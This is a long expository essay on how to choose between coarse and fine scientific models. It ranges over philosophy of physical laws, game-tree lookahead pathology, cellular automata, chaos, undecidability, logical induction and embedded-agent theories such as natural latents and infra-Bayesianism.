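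Suppose some unknown influence pushes the banknote. If a heavy particle carries the influence, its effect at low energy is tiny. For a particle of 1,000 GeV and a process at 3 electronvolts, about the energy of a chemical bond, the suppression factor is typically around (3 × 10⁻¹²)², or about 10⁻²³. If a light particle carries the influence and acts on ordinary matter strongly enough to move paper, experiments should already have found the particle.

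That leaves influences that appear only when enormous numbers of particles are arranged in a particular way. Carroll defines a theory's domain by energies and interaction strengths, which puts the note well inside it, while Cartwright defines it by the kinds of system that physicists have successfully modelled, which puts the note outside. Collider experiments test a few particles at a time, so they can't rule out a law that applies only to large assemblies. But such a law would contradict the framework of quantum field theory, and physicists have also tested quantum mechanics on large objects such as lasers and superconductors. Carroll seems to have the better case about the note, although his argument doesn't provide the missing model of it.

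Effective theories favour fundamentalism only in some respects. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani 2000) describes two ways of reading them. Many particle physicists expect a final theory beneath the present ones. The philosopher Tian Yu Cao and the physicist and historian Silvan Schweber instead see a never-ending tower of effective theories, each level with its own basic laws. If they are right, there is no finest law to prefer in every conflict, but the laws of each level could still hold everywhere within their range of energies.

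The distinction between the two readings goes back to the beginnings of the subject. According to *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (2026), a history of Steven Weinberg's early work, he seems to have begun in the mid-1970s to think of theories like the Standard Model as derived from a more fundamental field theory, rather than as the result of coarse-graining, as the physicist Kenneth Wilson did.

Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions the assumption, usually shared by both readings, that events at small distances fix what happens at large ones. The constants in a quantum field theory change with the distance at which physicists measure them. Adlam argues that, except at certain special points, the equations for this change work in both directions, so we can calculate the small-distance constants from the large-distance ones and vice versa. The mathematics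 alone therefore doesn't make the small more basic than the large. Adlam presents this as a possibility worth exploring, not as proof that the usual view is wrong.

A third reading limits what we should believe. Scientific realists think that successful theories are at least roughly right about things we can't observe, such as electrons. Porter Williams's *Scientific Realism Made Effective* (2017) argues that effective theories can support this kind of belief even though they aren't final. Chen's *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) describes the resulting position, "effective realism", as taking a theory's account of the world seriously only within the theory's range of validity. An effective realist can believe in the electrons in the banknote without believing that any known law is exact.

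Chen also raises a difficulty for effective realism. Effective theories describe particles moving in a smooth spacetime that remains well defined at arbitrarily small distances, including those far too small for the theories to apply. An effective realist can't drop this background, because the calculations need it, but has no justification for believing in it either. The philosopher Laura Ruetsche worries that the range of possible theories effective realists consider may be incomplete. If a future theory lay outside that range, their reasons for expecting today's account to survive might not apply. *Challenges to Effective Realism* tries to answer this worry.

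### Would the two camps bet differently?

A law is only one part of a fine model, and fundamentalism concerns only the law. To forecast where the banknote will land, we would also need the note's shape, the speed of the air all around it, and a way to calculate the result before the note lands. Even if every machine in the factory obeyed the laws of mechanics perfectly, the bench tests would still give the wrong breakdown rate for the fleet because they left out power surges. The theory of point-like molecules likewise got the elastic constants wrong because of its assumptions about molecules.

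The table shows the two sources of doubt separately, using invented figures. Each model is accurate only if its law applies and its inputs and approximations are good enough. We treat these two conditions as independent.

| Forecast | Inputs and approximations good enough | Law applies (fundamentalist / sceptic) | Model accurate (fundamentalist / sceptic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a planet next year | 99% | 99% / 99% | 98% / 98% |
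| Landing place of the banknote | 5% | 99% / 50% | 5% / 2.5% |
| A new device, carefully calculated but never built | 90% | 99% / 50% | 89% / 45% |

Both sides should trust the fine model for the planet, since Cartwright accepts that the planets fit Newton's models. For the note, both would do better to watch where a few other notes land than to trust the fine model. Their disagreement would lead them to act differently only for the new device, where the calculation is good but nobody has tested the law on anything similar.

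Suppose a prototype costs 2 million dollars and would reveal any fault, while a failure in use costs 10 million. Without a prototype, the fundamentalist expects to lose about 1.1 million and the sceptic 5.5 million, so only the sceptic builds one. Cartwright thinks people already behave like the sceptic when their own lives are at stake, insisting on small steps from what has worked before. But a fundamentalist who gave the calculation's inputs and approximations only a 70% chance of being good enough would expect to lose 3.1 million, and would also build the prototype.

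This is why Lipton finds only a loose connection between the philosophy and the practical advice. Cartwright recommends building shielded situations in which known laws work, and studying everything else with methods of its own. A fundamentalist can follow both recommendations, because physics may take centuries to model a society or a cell, if it ever does. Cartwright agrees with Lipton on this, and Hoefer recommends her philosophy to engineers "wholeheartedly".

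The camps may also differ over how long to pursue an unexplained error. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Astronomers who trusted Newton's law looked for a missing influence and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet and found none. General relativity, a better law, explained the discrepancy in 1915. Both searches ended in a mathematical law, as Hoefer would expect, but planets are the systems most favourable to his view. After years of failing to find a law for some feature of economies or ecosystems, a fundamentalist has more reason than Cartwright to keep looking.

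Belief in fundamental laws is a poor guide to research spending. In the 1980s, American physicists argued over the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator with an estimated cost of 4.4 billion dollars in 1987, which the government cancelled in 1993. Weinberg supported it partly because he thought particle physics was closer to the source of all explanation. The solid-state physicist Philip Anderson opposed it, although he accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. As Castellani explains, Anderson denied only that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world, and he thought studying complex matter was just as fundamental. Hoefer also denies that believing in such laws justifies spending the next 10 billion dollars on a bigger accelerator.

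The choice of view may matter more in fundamental physics. Adlam notes that if the small determines the large, there should be a complete and consistent theory of the smallest distances, and physicists have good reason to look for it. If it doesn't, such a theory need not exist, and they might learn more by asking how large-scale constraints shape what happens at small scales.

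## What if the fine model is right but cannot be computed?

Someone can be certain that a fine model is exactly right and still not know what it predicts. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has worked out the answer because there are too many possible games to check. Researchers call uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs "logical uncertainty". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists it as an open problem for reasoners that are part of the world they model.

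In this situation, the coarse model and a partial calculation with the fine model are both estimates of the fine model's unknown answer. A disagreement between them isn't evidence against the fine model's exact rules. But the partial calculation isn't necessarily more accurate just because it uses those rules.

### Looking ahead in games

A chess program can evaluate a position quickly, for example by counting the pieces. It can also follow the legal moves some way ahead, evaluate the positions it reaches, and work backwards, assuming each player always picks the move that looks best for them. This second method, called minimax, applies the rules exactly but still relies on quick evaluations wherever the search stops.

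In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau proved that searching deeper can lead to worse moves. In his simplest example, every position offers two moves, and whenever the choice matters, one move wins and the other loses. Suppose that judging whether a position is won or lost without searching ahead is right 90% of the time, and that the errors are independent.

Suppose a program must choose between a winning move and a losing move, and it judges each position correctly 90% of the time. If it evaluates only the positions right after the two moves and breaks ties at random, it chooses correctly 90% of the time. If it looks one move further, it scores each move by the opponent's reply that looks worse for the program. Both replies to the winning move leave the program winning, but misjudging either position makes the move look bad, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. After the losing move, one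 reply leaves the program losing and the other leaves it winning. The move looks good only if both positions look won, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The program now chooses correctly with probability 1 − (0.19 + 0.09)/2 = 86%.

| Moves searched | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 53% |

At great depth, both moves usually get the same score, and the program has to choose between them at random. Nau's theorem covers almost all regular trees of this kind and almost all patterns of error. If m moves are right and n are wrong, and the search stops before the end of the game, the chance of a correct choice tends to m/(m + n) as the search deepens, the same as picking a move at random.

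The theorem assumes that glances are equally accurate at every depth. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) found the same effect without that assumption, in a game Judea Pearl invented to study how efficient search methods are. The board is a square grid of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws away a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. If it is a one, whoever moved last wins. The obvious glance is a count of the ones, which becomes much more accurate near the end. Even so, looking further ahead tended to help only in positions within about seven moves of the end. In longer games it hurt more and more often, unless the search almost reached the end.

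### Why do most real games escape?

Deeper search makes chess and checkers programs stronger. The most common explanation, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding*, is that nearby positions in real games have related values. A chess player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead two moves later, whereas the squares in Pearl's game are independent. Later models with correlated values for neighbouring positions did not show the problem.

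Early endings also help, because a program can score a finished game without error. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites analyses in which the problem goes away once the share of positions that end the game passes a threshold. For the two-move example, the threshold is about 29%, above which errors disappear faster than the search multiplies them.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) concluded in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that looking ahead does the most harm when there are many moves to choose from, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the program's scores take only a few distinct values. They found that looking ahead can also hurt in real games, with examples from chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order.

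*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) found a different cause in a newer method, made famous by the Go program AlphaGo, that scores a move by averaging over the positions examined after it. Suppose every position has two moves and every mistake loses. One move after the right choice, all the positions are won, compared with half after the wrong choice. Seven moves after the choice, the figures are 67.2% and 66.4%, so an average over many deep positions can hardly distinguish the two choices, even if every position is judged correctly.

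In their artificial games, when every mistake lost the game, searching more positions made the choice of move worse at every setting they tested. The effect almost vanished when a move other than the best one lost only half the time. In 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move lost the advantage, but they left open whether the effect occurs in real applications of the method.

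Looking ahead can also fail because a program has to guess what it doesn't know about the situation. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022), about a program for Pokémon battles, reports that looking too many turns ahead made its decisions worse. Each turn adds assumptions about the opponent's choices, hidden information and random numbers. Part of this uncertainty is about the facts, and a faster computer would not remove that part.

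### Simple patterns from complicated rules

In a cellular automaton, a fixed rule updates a row of cells step by step. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three colours, and so 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some of these produce patterns that look random. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that for many of them, no method of prediction is drastically faster than running the rule step by step, a property he called computational irreducibility. (Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) give it a formal definition.)

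The word "drastically" matters because *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) shows how to speed up any one-dimensional automaton somewhat by combining several steps into one larger rule. But a much larger speedup is possible if you don't need to know the colour of every cell.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for exact coarse versions of all 256 rules. They grouped cells into blocks and gave each block a single colour. To satisfy closure, running the fine rule and then coarsening the result had to give the same row as coarsening first and then running the coarse rule, for every starting row. They found exact coarse versions for 240 rules. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these with left and right swapped, black and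 white swapped, or both.

In Rule 146, for example, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black now, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting pattern looks random. But checking the possible combinations shows that three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row one step earlier, and so from nine three steps earlier. If we group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only when all its cells are black, a block will be black three steps later exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are black now. We can therefore predict that large black regions will shrink steadily from their edges without following the small-scale pattern.

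The count of 240 is less impressive than it sounds because some of the coarse versions are trivial. Rule 110 is computationally universal, so it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Its simplest coarse version predicts only that certain patterns, such as white-black-white-black-white, never appear after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a more useful coarse version of another universal automaton, one with 14 colours. This coarse version tracks three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything else.

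*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) used a faster method to search larger blocks. It found 56 new links between rules, but no coarse version of any of the 16 exceptions. Nobody knows whether one exists. Even for the other rules, the coarse version describes only blocks of cells, so finding the colour of a single cell may still require running the full rule.

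### Small errors in the starting state

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow rapidly. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole part each time. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.301 gives almost the same numbers at first, but after eight steps the two values are 0.8 and 0.056.

The error doubles at every step, so an error of one in a million grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately adds only ten steps. In general,

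forecast horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error).

The average is much easier to predict. For almost every starting number, half of the values lie above 0.5 in the long run. But a computer can get even this wrong while using the exact rule. If it stores the starting number to 53 binary digits, each doubling removes one digit, so every value from the 53rd step on is zero.

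The paths of individual air molecules in a room become unpredictable much faster. *Prediction* (2010) notes that this takes a few collisions. A molecule travels roughly 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision magnifies a small error in its path a few hundred times. An error of a trillionth of a molecule's width can grow to the full width in about five collisions, which takes less than a billionth of a second. The air's pressure stays predictable throughout.

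We can estimate when to switch from a detailed forecast to a long-term average. Suppose the temperature on a given date typically differs from its long-term average by 4°C, and a detailed forecast starts with an error of 0.25°C that doubles every two days. The error reaches 4°C after eight days, and from then on the long-term average is the better forecast. Eventually the detailed forecast is no better than the temperature from a randomly chosen year, with a typical error of 4 × √2, or about 5.7°C. Forecasters can make the switch gradual by running the detailed model from many slightly different starting states and averaging the results. If the model is right, this average approaches the long-term average as the runs spread apart.

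### Slow or undecidable?

Some questions about a fine model just take a long time to answer. Others are undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. Rule 110 provides examples of both. Finding the colour of one cell after a million steps takes about a trillion updates, which an ordinary computer can do. But no algorithm can determine, for every starting row, whether the system will ever settle into a blank state.

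*On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) describes rule 110 as "inherently sequential", so adding processors would not make the calculation drastically faster. This conclusion depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption.

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues proved in *More Really is Different* (2008) that large-scale properties of a material can also be undecidable. Their model is an infinite grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and interacting with its neighbours in a repeating pattern. The lowest-energy arrangement can encode the history of a cellular automaton, so a question about the whole material can amount to asking what the automaton will eventually do. They conclude that many large-scale properties cannot in general be derived from the microscopic description, and that understanding them would probably take further insight even if physicists had a theory of everything.

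In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved a similar result about the spectral gap, the energy needed to raise a quantum material from its lowest state to the next. No algorithm can determine correctly, for every infinite two-dimensional material, whether it has such a gap, even when given the interactions between its particles.

Both results concern general methods for infinite systems. Physicists can still solve particular infinite grids, and a computer could in principle check every arrangement of a finite grid of magnets. A ten-by-ten grid has about 10³⁰ arrangements, which would take 40 trillion years to check at a billion a second. For a real piece of material, the obstacle is therefore computing time. But the undecidability results do rule out any general method of using calculations on small samples to determine with certainty how an infinite one behaves.

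It is also hard to be sure that a calculation has to be slow. For decades, many computer scientists assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is the logic puzzle of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of short conditions all hold. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this assumption is false, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Computational Complexity*. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as e^(n/√log n). For 1,000 variables that is about 10¹⁶⁵ steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for trying every combination, and both are far too many to run in practice. It is still unknown whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, a question called P versus NP. Someone who uses a coarse model only because the exact calculation is slow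 should be ready to drop it if a faster method appears.

### Beliefs as market prices

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so someone certain of the rules of chess must also be certain of everything that follows from them, including the result of perfect play.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, replace this demand with a weaker one, called the logical induction criterion. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each statement has a share that is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 50% probability and will buy or sell at that price. A separate process proves more and more statements, which shows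 what their shares are worth.

The traders are computer programs that run in polynomial time, so their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Roughly, the reasoner meets the criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates more and more traders, limits each one's budget, and sets prices each day at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing.

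A coarse model can act as a trader. Suppose that every day traders can bet on whether the first player wins from a new position in some large game, and that the answer is proved later. The coarse model picks out positions that look good at a glance, and 70% of these turn out to be wins. If their shares cost 50 cents, buying one each time gains 20 cents on average, or about 200 dollars over 1,000 positions. Because the questions never run out, the profit would have no limit, so the criterion rules out a price that stays at 50 cents forever. The average price of these shares has to approach 70 cents.

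A partial search can be another trader. If it correctly identifies which of the good-looking positions are really won, it profits by buying shares in those and selling shares in the others, until the prices reflect what it has found. If searching deeper makes it less accurate, so that only 60% of the shares it buys at 70 cents pay out, it loses an average of 10 cents a share and its budget shrinks. Like the models that abstain, a trader can stay out of questions it doesn't cover.

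### Why the guarantee doesn't settle today's conflict

The criterion forbids only unlimited profits. Suppose the market kept the price at 50 cents for the first million days and got it right from then on. The trader in the example would make about 200,000 dollars, a finite amount, so the market could still meet the criterion. We can change the prices on any finite number of days to anything we like without affecting whether a market meets the criterion, so two reasoners can both meet it and still give opposite answers today.

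The method for combining abstaining models has a stronger guarantee in this respect, because it limits the extra loss after any number of forecasts. But both methods learn from outcomes, and a share in a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved never pays out. Its price eventually settles between zero and one dollar, but there is never an outcome to check that price against.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account of the theory, presents it as a first step towards models of rational behaviour for reasoners with limited deductive ability.

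Someone who has to choose now can test both the coarse model and the partial calculation on smaller problems with known answers, such as game positions close enough to the end to search completely. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting how decision quality changes with the amount of search before relying on their method in a new area. If more calculation brings the answers closer to the exact ones, that is a good reason to prefer the partial calculation to the coarse model. Larger problems may still behave differently, as in Pearl's game, where looking ahead helps in short games but often hurts in long ones.

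## Why is there no general rule for an agent inside the world it models?

A scientist who tests two models on solved problems is outside both models and can decide what they should predict, how their terms correspond and when to stop calculating. An embedded agent is part of the world it models and smaller than it. It has to make the same decisions with the limited resources that also run its models. Demski and Garrabrant treat the use of several models of one world, at different levels of detail, as an open problem for such an agent.

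An agent with limited processing power has to use its less accurate models most of the time and decide when to switch to a better one. The models don't match exactly, so the agent has to translate between them, and they may seriously contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, because the coarse model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revising. Demski and Garrabrant think standard probability theory describes this situation poorly.

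The two cases are hard to tell apart because the size of a contradiction doesn't show how serious it is. In the factory example, the models differ by 27 points on a new machine and by only seven on the whole fleet. The larger gap is mostly due to wear, which the log is known to leave out, while the smaller one comes from power surges that nobody had thought of.

### What would a general rule have to do?

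Demski and Garrabrant's account of embedded agents suggests five requirements.

The rule would have to work even when none of the agent's models is true. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two models, which give heads a probability of 40% and 60%. Each head multiplies the odds for the second model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one of two wrong models. With more flips, the agent will keep switching from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in the other. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theory of an ideal learner, avoids this problem by considering every environment that a computer program could generate. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no agent inside one of those environments could run it.

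No outside judge can tell the agent how the coarse and fine models correspond. The agent has to work out for itself what "temperature" means in terms of molecules, and notice when it has made a mistake.

Deciding whether to run the fine model also takes computation, which the rule has to count. The rule therefore can't require the agent to work out the result of every option before choosing.

An agent must be able to add new concepts to its models. When physicists began to regard heat as molecular motion instead of a fluid, people who wanted a warm house could keep that goal because they had defined it at the coarse level. But coarse concepts can change too, and Demski and Garrabrant leave open what should happen to an agent's goals when they do.

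Finally, the rule has to cover the agent itself. If the factory's manager believes that 37% of the machines will break and therefore rests the worn ones, fewer will break. An accurate model of the factory has to include the manager's response to the forecast.

The methods that scientists and forecasters already use each depend on something that an embedded agent may not have.

| Method | What it takes as given |
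|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | A true model among the candidates |
| Stacking | A choice of which data the forecasts should fit |
| Discrepancy terms | Prior knowledge of how the simulator errs |
| Reconciliation | A known link between the levels |
| Models that abstain | A judgement of when each model applies |
| Breakdown scales | Neglected terms that shrink in a known order |
| Logical induction | Far more computing time than any real agent has |

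### Comparing the effects of interventions

Theories of causal abstraction compare two models by what they predict when somebody changes the system. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses cholesterol as an example. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave conflicting results. The total combines LDL, which increases the risk, and HDL, which lowers it.

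In an invented example, each unit of LDL adds 2 points to a patient's risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. A diet that raises LDL by 10 units adds 20 points, and one that raises HDL by 10 units subtracts 10. In a model that contains only total cholesterol, both diets are the same intervention, "raise the total by 10", so the model has to give the same forecast for both.

Rubenstein and colleagues use two maps to define when a coarse model is an exact transformation of a fine one. One map takes the fine variables to the coarse ones, and the other takes each allowed intervention on the fine model to an intervention on the coarse model. For every allowed intervention, summarising the fine model's result must give the same probabilities as running the coarse model under the matching intervention. The second map must also preserve order, so that if we can carry out one intervention by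 adding a step to another, we can do the same with their coarse versions.

Whether a coarse model passes the test depends on which interventions are allowed. If doctors used only diets that raised LDL and HDL equally, adding 10 units to total cholesterol would always add 5 points to the score, so total cholesterol would be a good variable. Several coarse models can also pass the test, and Rubenstein and colleagues give no criterion for choosing among them.

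Most coarse models in science agree with the fine model only approximately. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of El Niño, which climate scientists can describe with a few states instead of detailed maps of Pacific winds and sea temperatures. The paper measures the disagreement as the largest gap between the two routes across all allowed interventions and background conditions. For the two diets, the best single forecast is a rise of 5 points, which is wrong by 15 points for each.

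The largest gap can be misleading if it comes from a case that rarely happens. Someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average gap, weighted by how likely each way of carrying out the intervention is. If 90% of the diets that raise total cholesterol do so through LDL, the best forecast is a rise of 20 points, and the average gap is only 3.

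They also ask which model we could change to remove the disagreement. If each coarse variable summarises a separate group of fine variables, we can always rewrite the fine model's equations to make the coarse model exact. Rewriting the coarse model doesn't always work. Suppose switch 1 sets switch 2, which sets switch 3, and the coarse model treats switches 1 and 3 as one unit. The unit then both affects switch 2 and is affected by it, so the coarse model would need a causal loop, which this theory excludes.

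The forecast of 5 points would be exact only if we gave LDL and HDL the same effect of half a point per unit. Their effects really do differ, so this result is not evidence against the fine model.

Halpern and Beckers had earlier objected that the exact test lets a convenient choice of probabilities hide a mismatch between the models, as *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) explains. For example, if a lamp lights on heads in one model and on tails in the other, a fair coin gives a 50% chance of light in both. The paper's own framework avoids this by requiring the models to agree about interventions whatever the probabilities are.

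Causal abstraction measures how far a coarse model and a fine model are from each other, once someone has supplied a map between them, the allowed interventions and a measure of distance. It doesn't measure how far either model is from the world, so it doesn't show which one to trust.

### Do two reasoners mean the same thing?

An agent without an outside judge would benefit from concepts that are guaranteed to translate between its models. Wentworth and Lorell found conditions that guarantee this in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each explain their observations by a hidden variable, called a latent. A gas in equilibrium illustrates the argument.

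1. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas.
2. Each has a latent that accounts for the whole connection between the regions. Once we know the latent, the state of one region tells us nothing more about the other.
3. Alice can also work out her latent from either region alone. Temperature meets this condition very nearly, because a measurement in any region gives almost the same value.
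4. Both regions therefore contain the value of Alice's latent. Everything they have in common depends on Bob's latent, so Bob's latent must fix the value of Alice's, whatever else it includes.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets the conditions in steps 2 and 3, and they prove that only natural latents come with the guarantee. Bob could choose the complete state of either region as his latent, since either one accounts for the connection. Alice's latent follows from both choices only if each region alone determines it.

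The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether most flips were heads, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, and knowing the first leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the second. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

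Some systems have no natural latent. For example, two weather stations might each report rain on half of all days and agree on 75% of days. Every combination of reports sometimes occurs, so no fact about the weather both explains why the reports tend to agree and can be read with certainty from either report alone.

Step 1 assumes that the models agree, so the theorem can't serve as a general rule for settling their disagreements. If one model predicts that 30% of the machines will break and the other predicts 37%, the theorem doesn't apply to that forecast. If the models agree about other observations, the theorem can still show that a term such as "temperature" has the same meaning in both, which would rule out a faulty translation as the cause of the disagreement.

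### Concepts that answer questions cheaply

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers whole systems of concepts. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The only goal is to fetch as little text as possible, so it helps to keep information shared by several questions in its own notebook.

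*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and then three words are drawn at random, each from two possible words on that topic. The topic takes one bit to record, and so does each word once the topic is known. The table compares three ways to file this information.

| Question | Bits needed | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
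|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the second system is perfect for every question. In the others, the clerk sometimes reads the topic more than once. Eisenstat proved that if two systems both come close enough to the minimum for every question, they must contain roughly the same concepts, filed under roughly the same questions. The theory also allows new concepts that can't be defined in the agent's old terms.

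However, the theorem compares two ways of organising the same probabilities. Like natural latents, it assumes that the forecasts don't conflict. Demski also points out that a near-perfect system doesn't always exist, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, since the clerks can do any amount of work with the notebooks they fetch.

In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski notes a practical problem with the version of the theory that uses written records. A flip of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time carries only about 0.08 bits of information, but writing down the result takes at least one bit. Taking the coin's bias into account therefore doesn't shorten the record unless we record several flips together. He suggests symbols of varying cost as a remedy, but hasn't worked out the details.

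The theory also gives no procedure for finding good concepts. Kirchner scored several existing procedures on the internal states of small language models. One that looks for rarely active features did best on the openings of children's stories. A standard statistical method that looks for the broadest patterns did better when the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared earlier. Kirchner did not test the theory's main claim, that two high-scoring systems contain the same concepts.

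### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, comes closest to settling a conflict between models. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent compares actions by their worst expected result across the set and chooses the best.

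Suppose the factory's engineers say only that a new machine breaks at least 10% of the time and a worn one at least 50%, because the bench may have missed other hazards. The maintenance office says only that the average rate is 37% across the fleet, which is half new and half worn. The two rates must then add up to 74%, so a new machine breaks between 10% and 24% of the time and a worn one between 50% and 64%. These ranges include the true rates of 19% and 55%, and neither the engineers nor the office had to know about power surges to provide the figures behind them.

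The range for new machines can guide a decision. Suppose a breakdown during an urgent job costs 1,000 dollars and a backup machine costs 200. The worst case without a backup is an expected loss of 240 dollars, so the manager pays for the backup. The true expected loss is 190 dollars, so the manager is slightly too cautious. A much wider range could make such caution expensive.

As evidence arrives, the agent updates the distributions in the set and keeps track of how well it would have done under each in the outcomes that did not occur. Without that record, choosing by the worst case could lead the agent to abandon its earlier plans. Under suitable conditions, an agent that starts with many such hypotheses will eventually do nearly as well as any true hypothesis among them guarantees, even if none of them describes the whole world.

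The factory models stopped conflicting because the engineers weakened their claim from "exactly 10%" to "at least 10%". If they had insisted on the exact figures, no pair of rates would have satisfied both models, and the theory would not have shown which claim to weaken. New evidence could still count against the exact figures if the agent had also considered a weaker version. The basic theory puts no limit on computation either. Kosoy's later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, includes hypotheses about which computations the physical world runs, among them the agent's own program.

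### What is provably impossible?

Being smaller than the world doesn't by itself prevent an agent from having a true model of it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the exact laws of physics and the world's starting state could take little space to write down, so an agent might know both and be left with only logical uncertainty.

They do describe two strict limits. One follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. No computable set of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so an agent that reasons about such a theory must sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs.

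The other difficulty arises when the world reacts to the agent's forecast. Suppose an agent has to announce the probability that a road crew will build to the north. The crew builds south if the announced probability is 50% or more and north if it is less, so every possible announcement is wrong. Reflective oracles, a mathematical device developed by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, avoid this problem by answering at random in the borderline case. Suppose the crew asks the oracle only whether north is more likely than not, then builds south on a "yes" and north on a "no". If the two answers are equally likely, the crew builds north half the time and a forecast of 50% is right. But agents that use reflective oracles need unlimited processing power.

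Natural latents have a proven limit too, because a concept that isn't natural will fail to translate into at least some models that make the same predictions. None of these results rules out a less ambitious rule that an agent had enough computing power to run and that usually chose the better of two conflicting models, but the four theories don't supply one.

### Is a general rule needed?

A reader of *Embedded World-Models*, the 2018 online version of Demski and Garrabrant's discussion, argued that looking for a general rule is a mistake because theories of ideal reasoning share a basic flaw. These theories typically recommend searching through all the strategies an agent could carry out to find the best one, but that search is usually too large for any agent to complete. Any good practical advice, such as averaging several models, is already part of one of those strategies, so the ideal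 adds only a search that no agent can do.

Another reader replied that perfect play in chess also requires an impossible search, yet programs that search only a few moves ahead play well. The critic answered that many methods approach the same ideal, and some do badly when cut short. For example, ten terms of one series for pi give 3.04, while another series gives 3.1416 after only a few terms. The critic has the stronger argument, because in Nau's games cutting a perfect method short can be worse than not searching at all.

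Experience with large simulations also supports a local approach. In a 2004 RAND report on military models, Paul Davis warns that detailed components usually depend on assumptions specific to the purpose they were built for, some of them unstated. A single rule for combining such models could easily miss those assumptions. Engineers can switch from fluid equations to molecules at a chosen Knudsen number without a theory of embedded agents.

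Demski and Garrabrant would accept that perhaps nobody will ever run the theory they want. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies an impractical model to understand practical ones. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't show that the research will improve anyone's forecasts.

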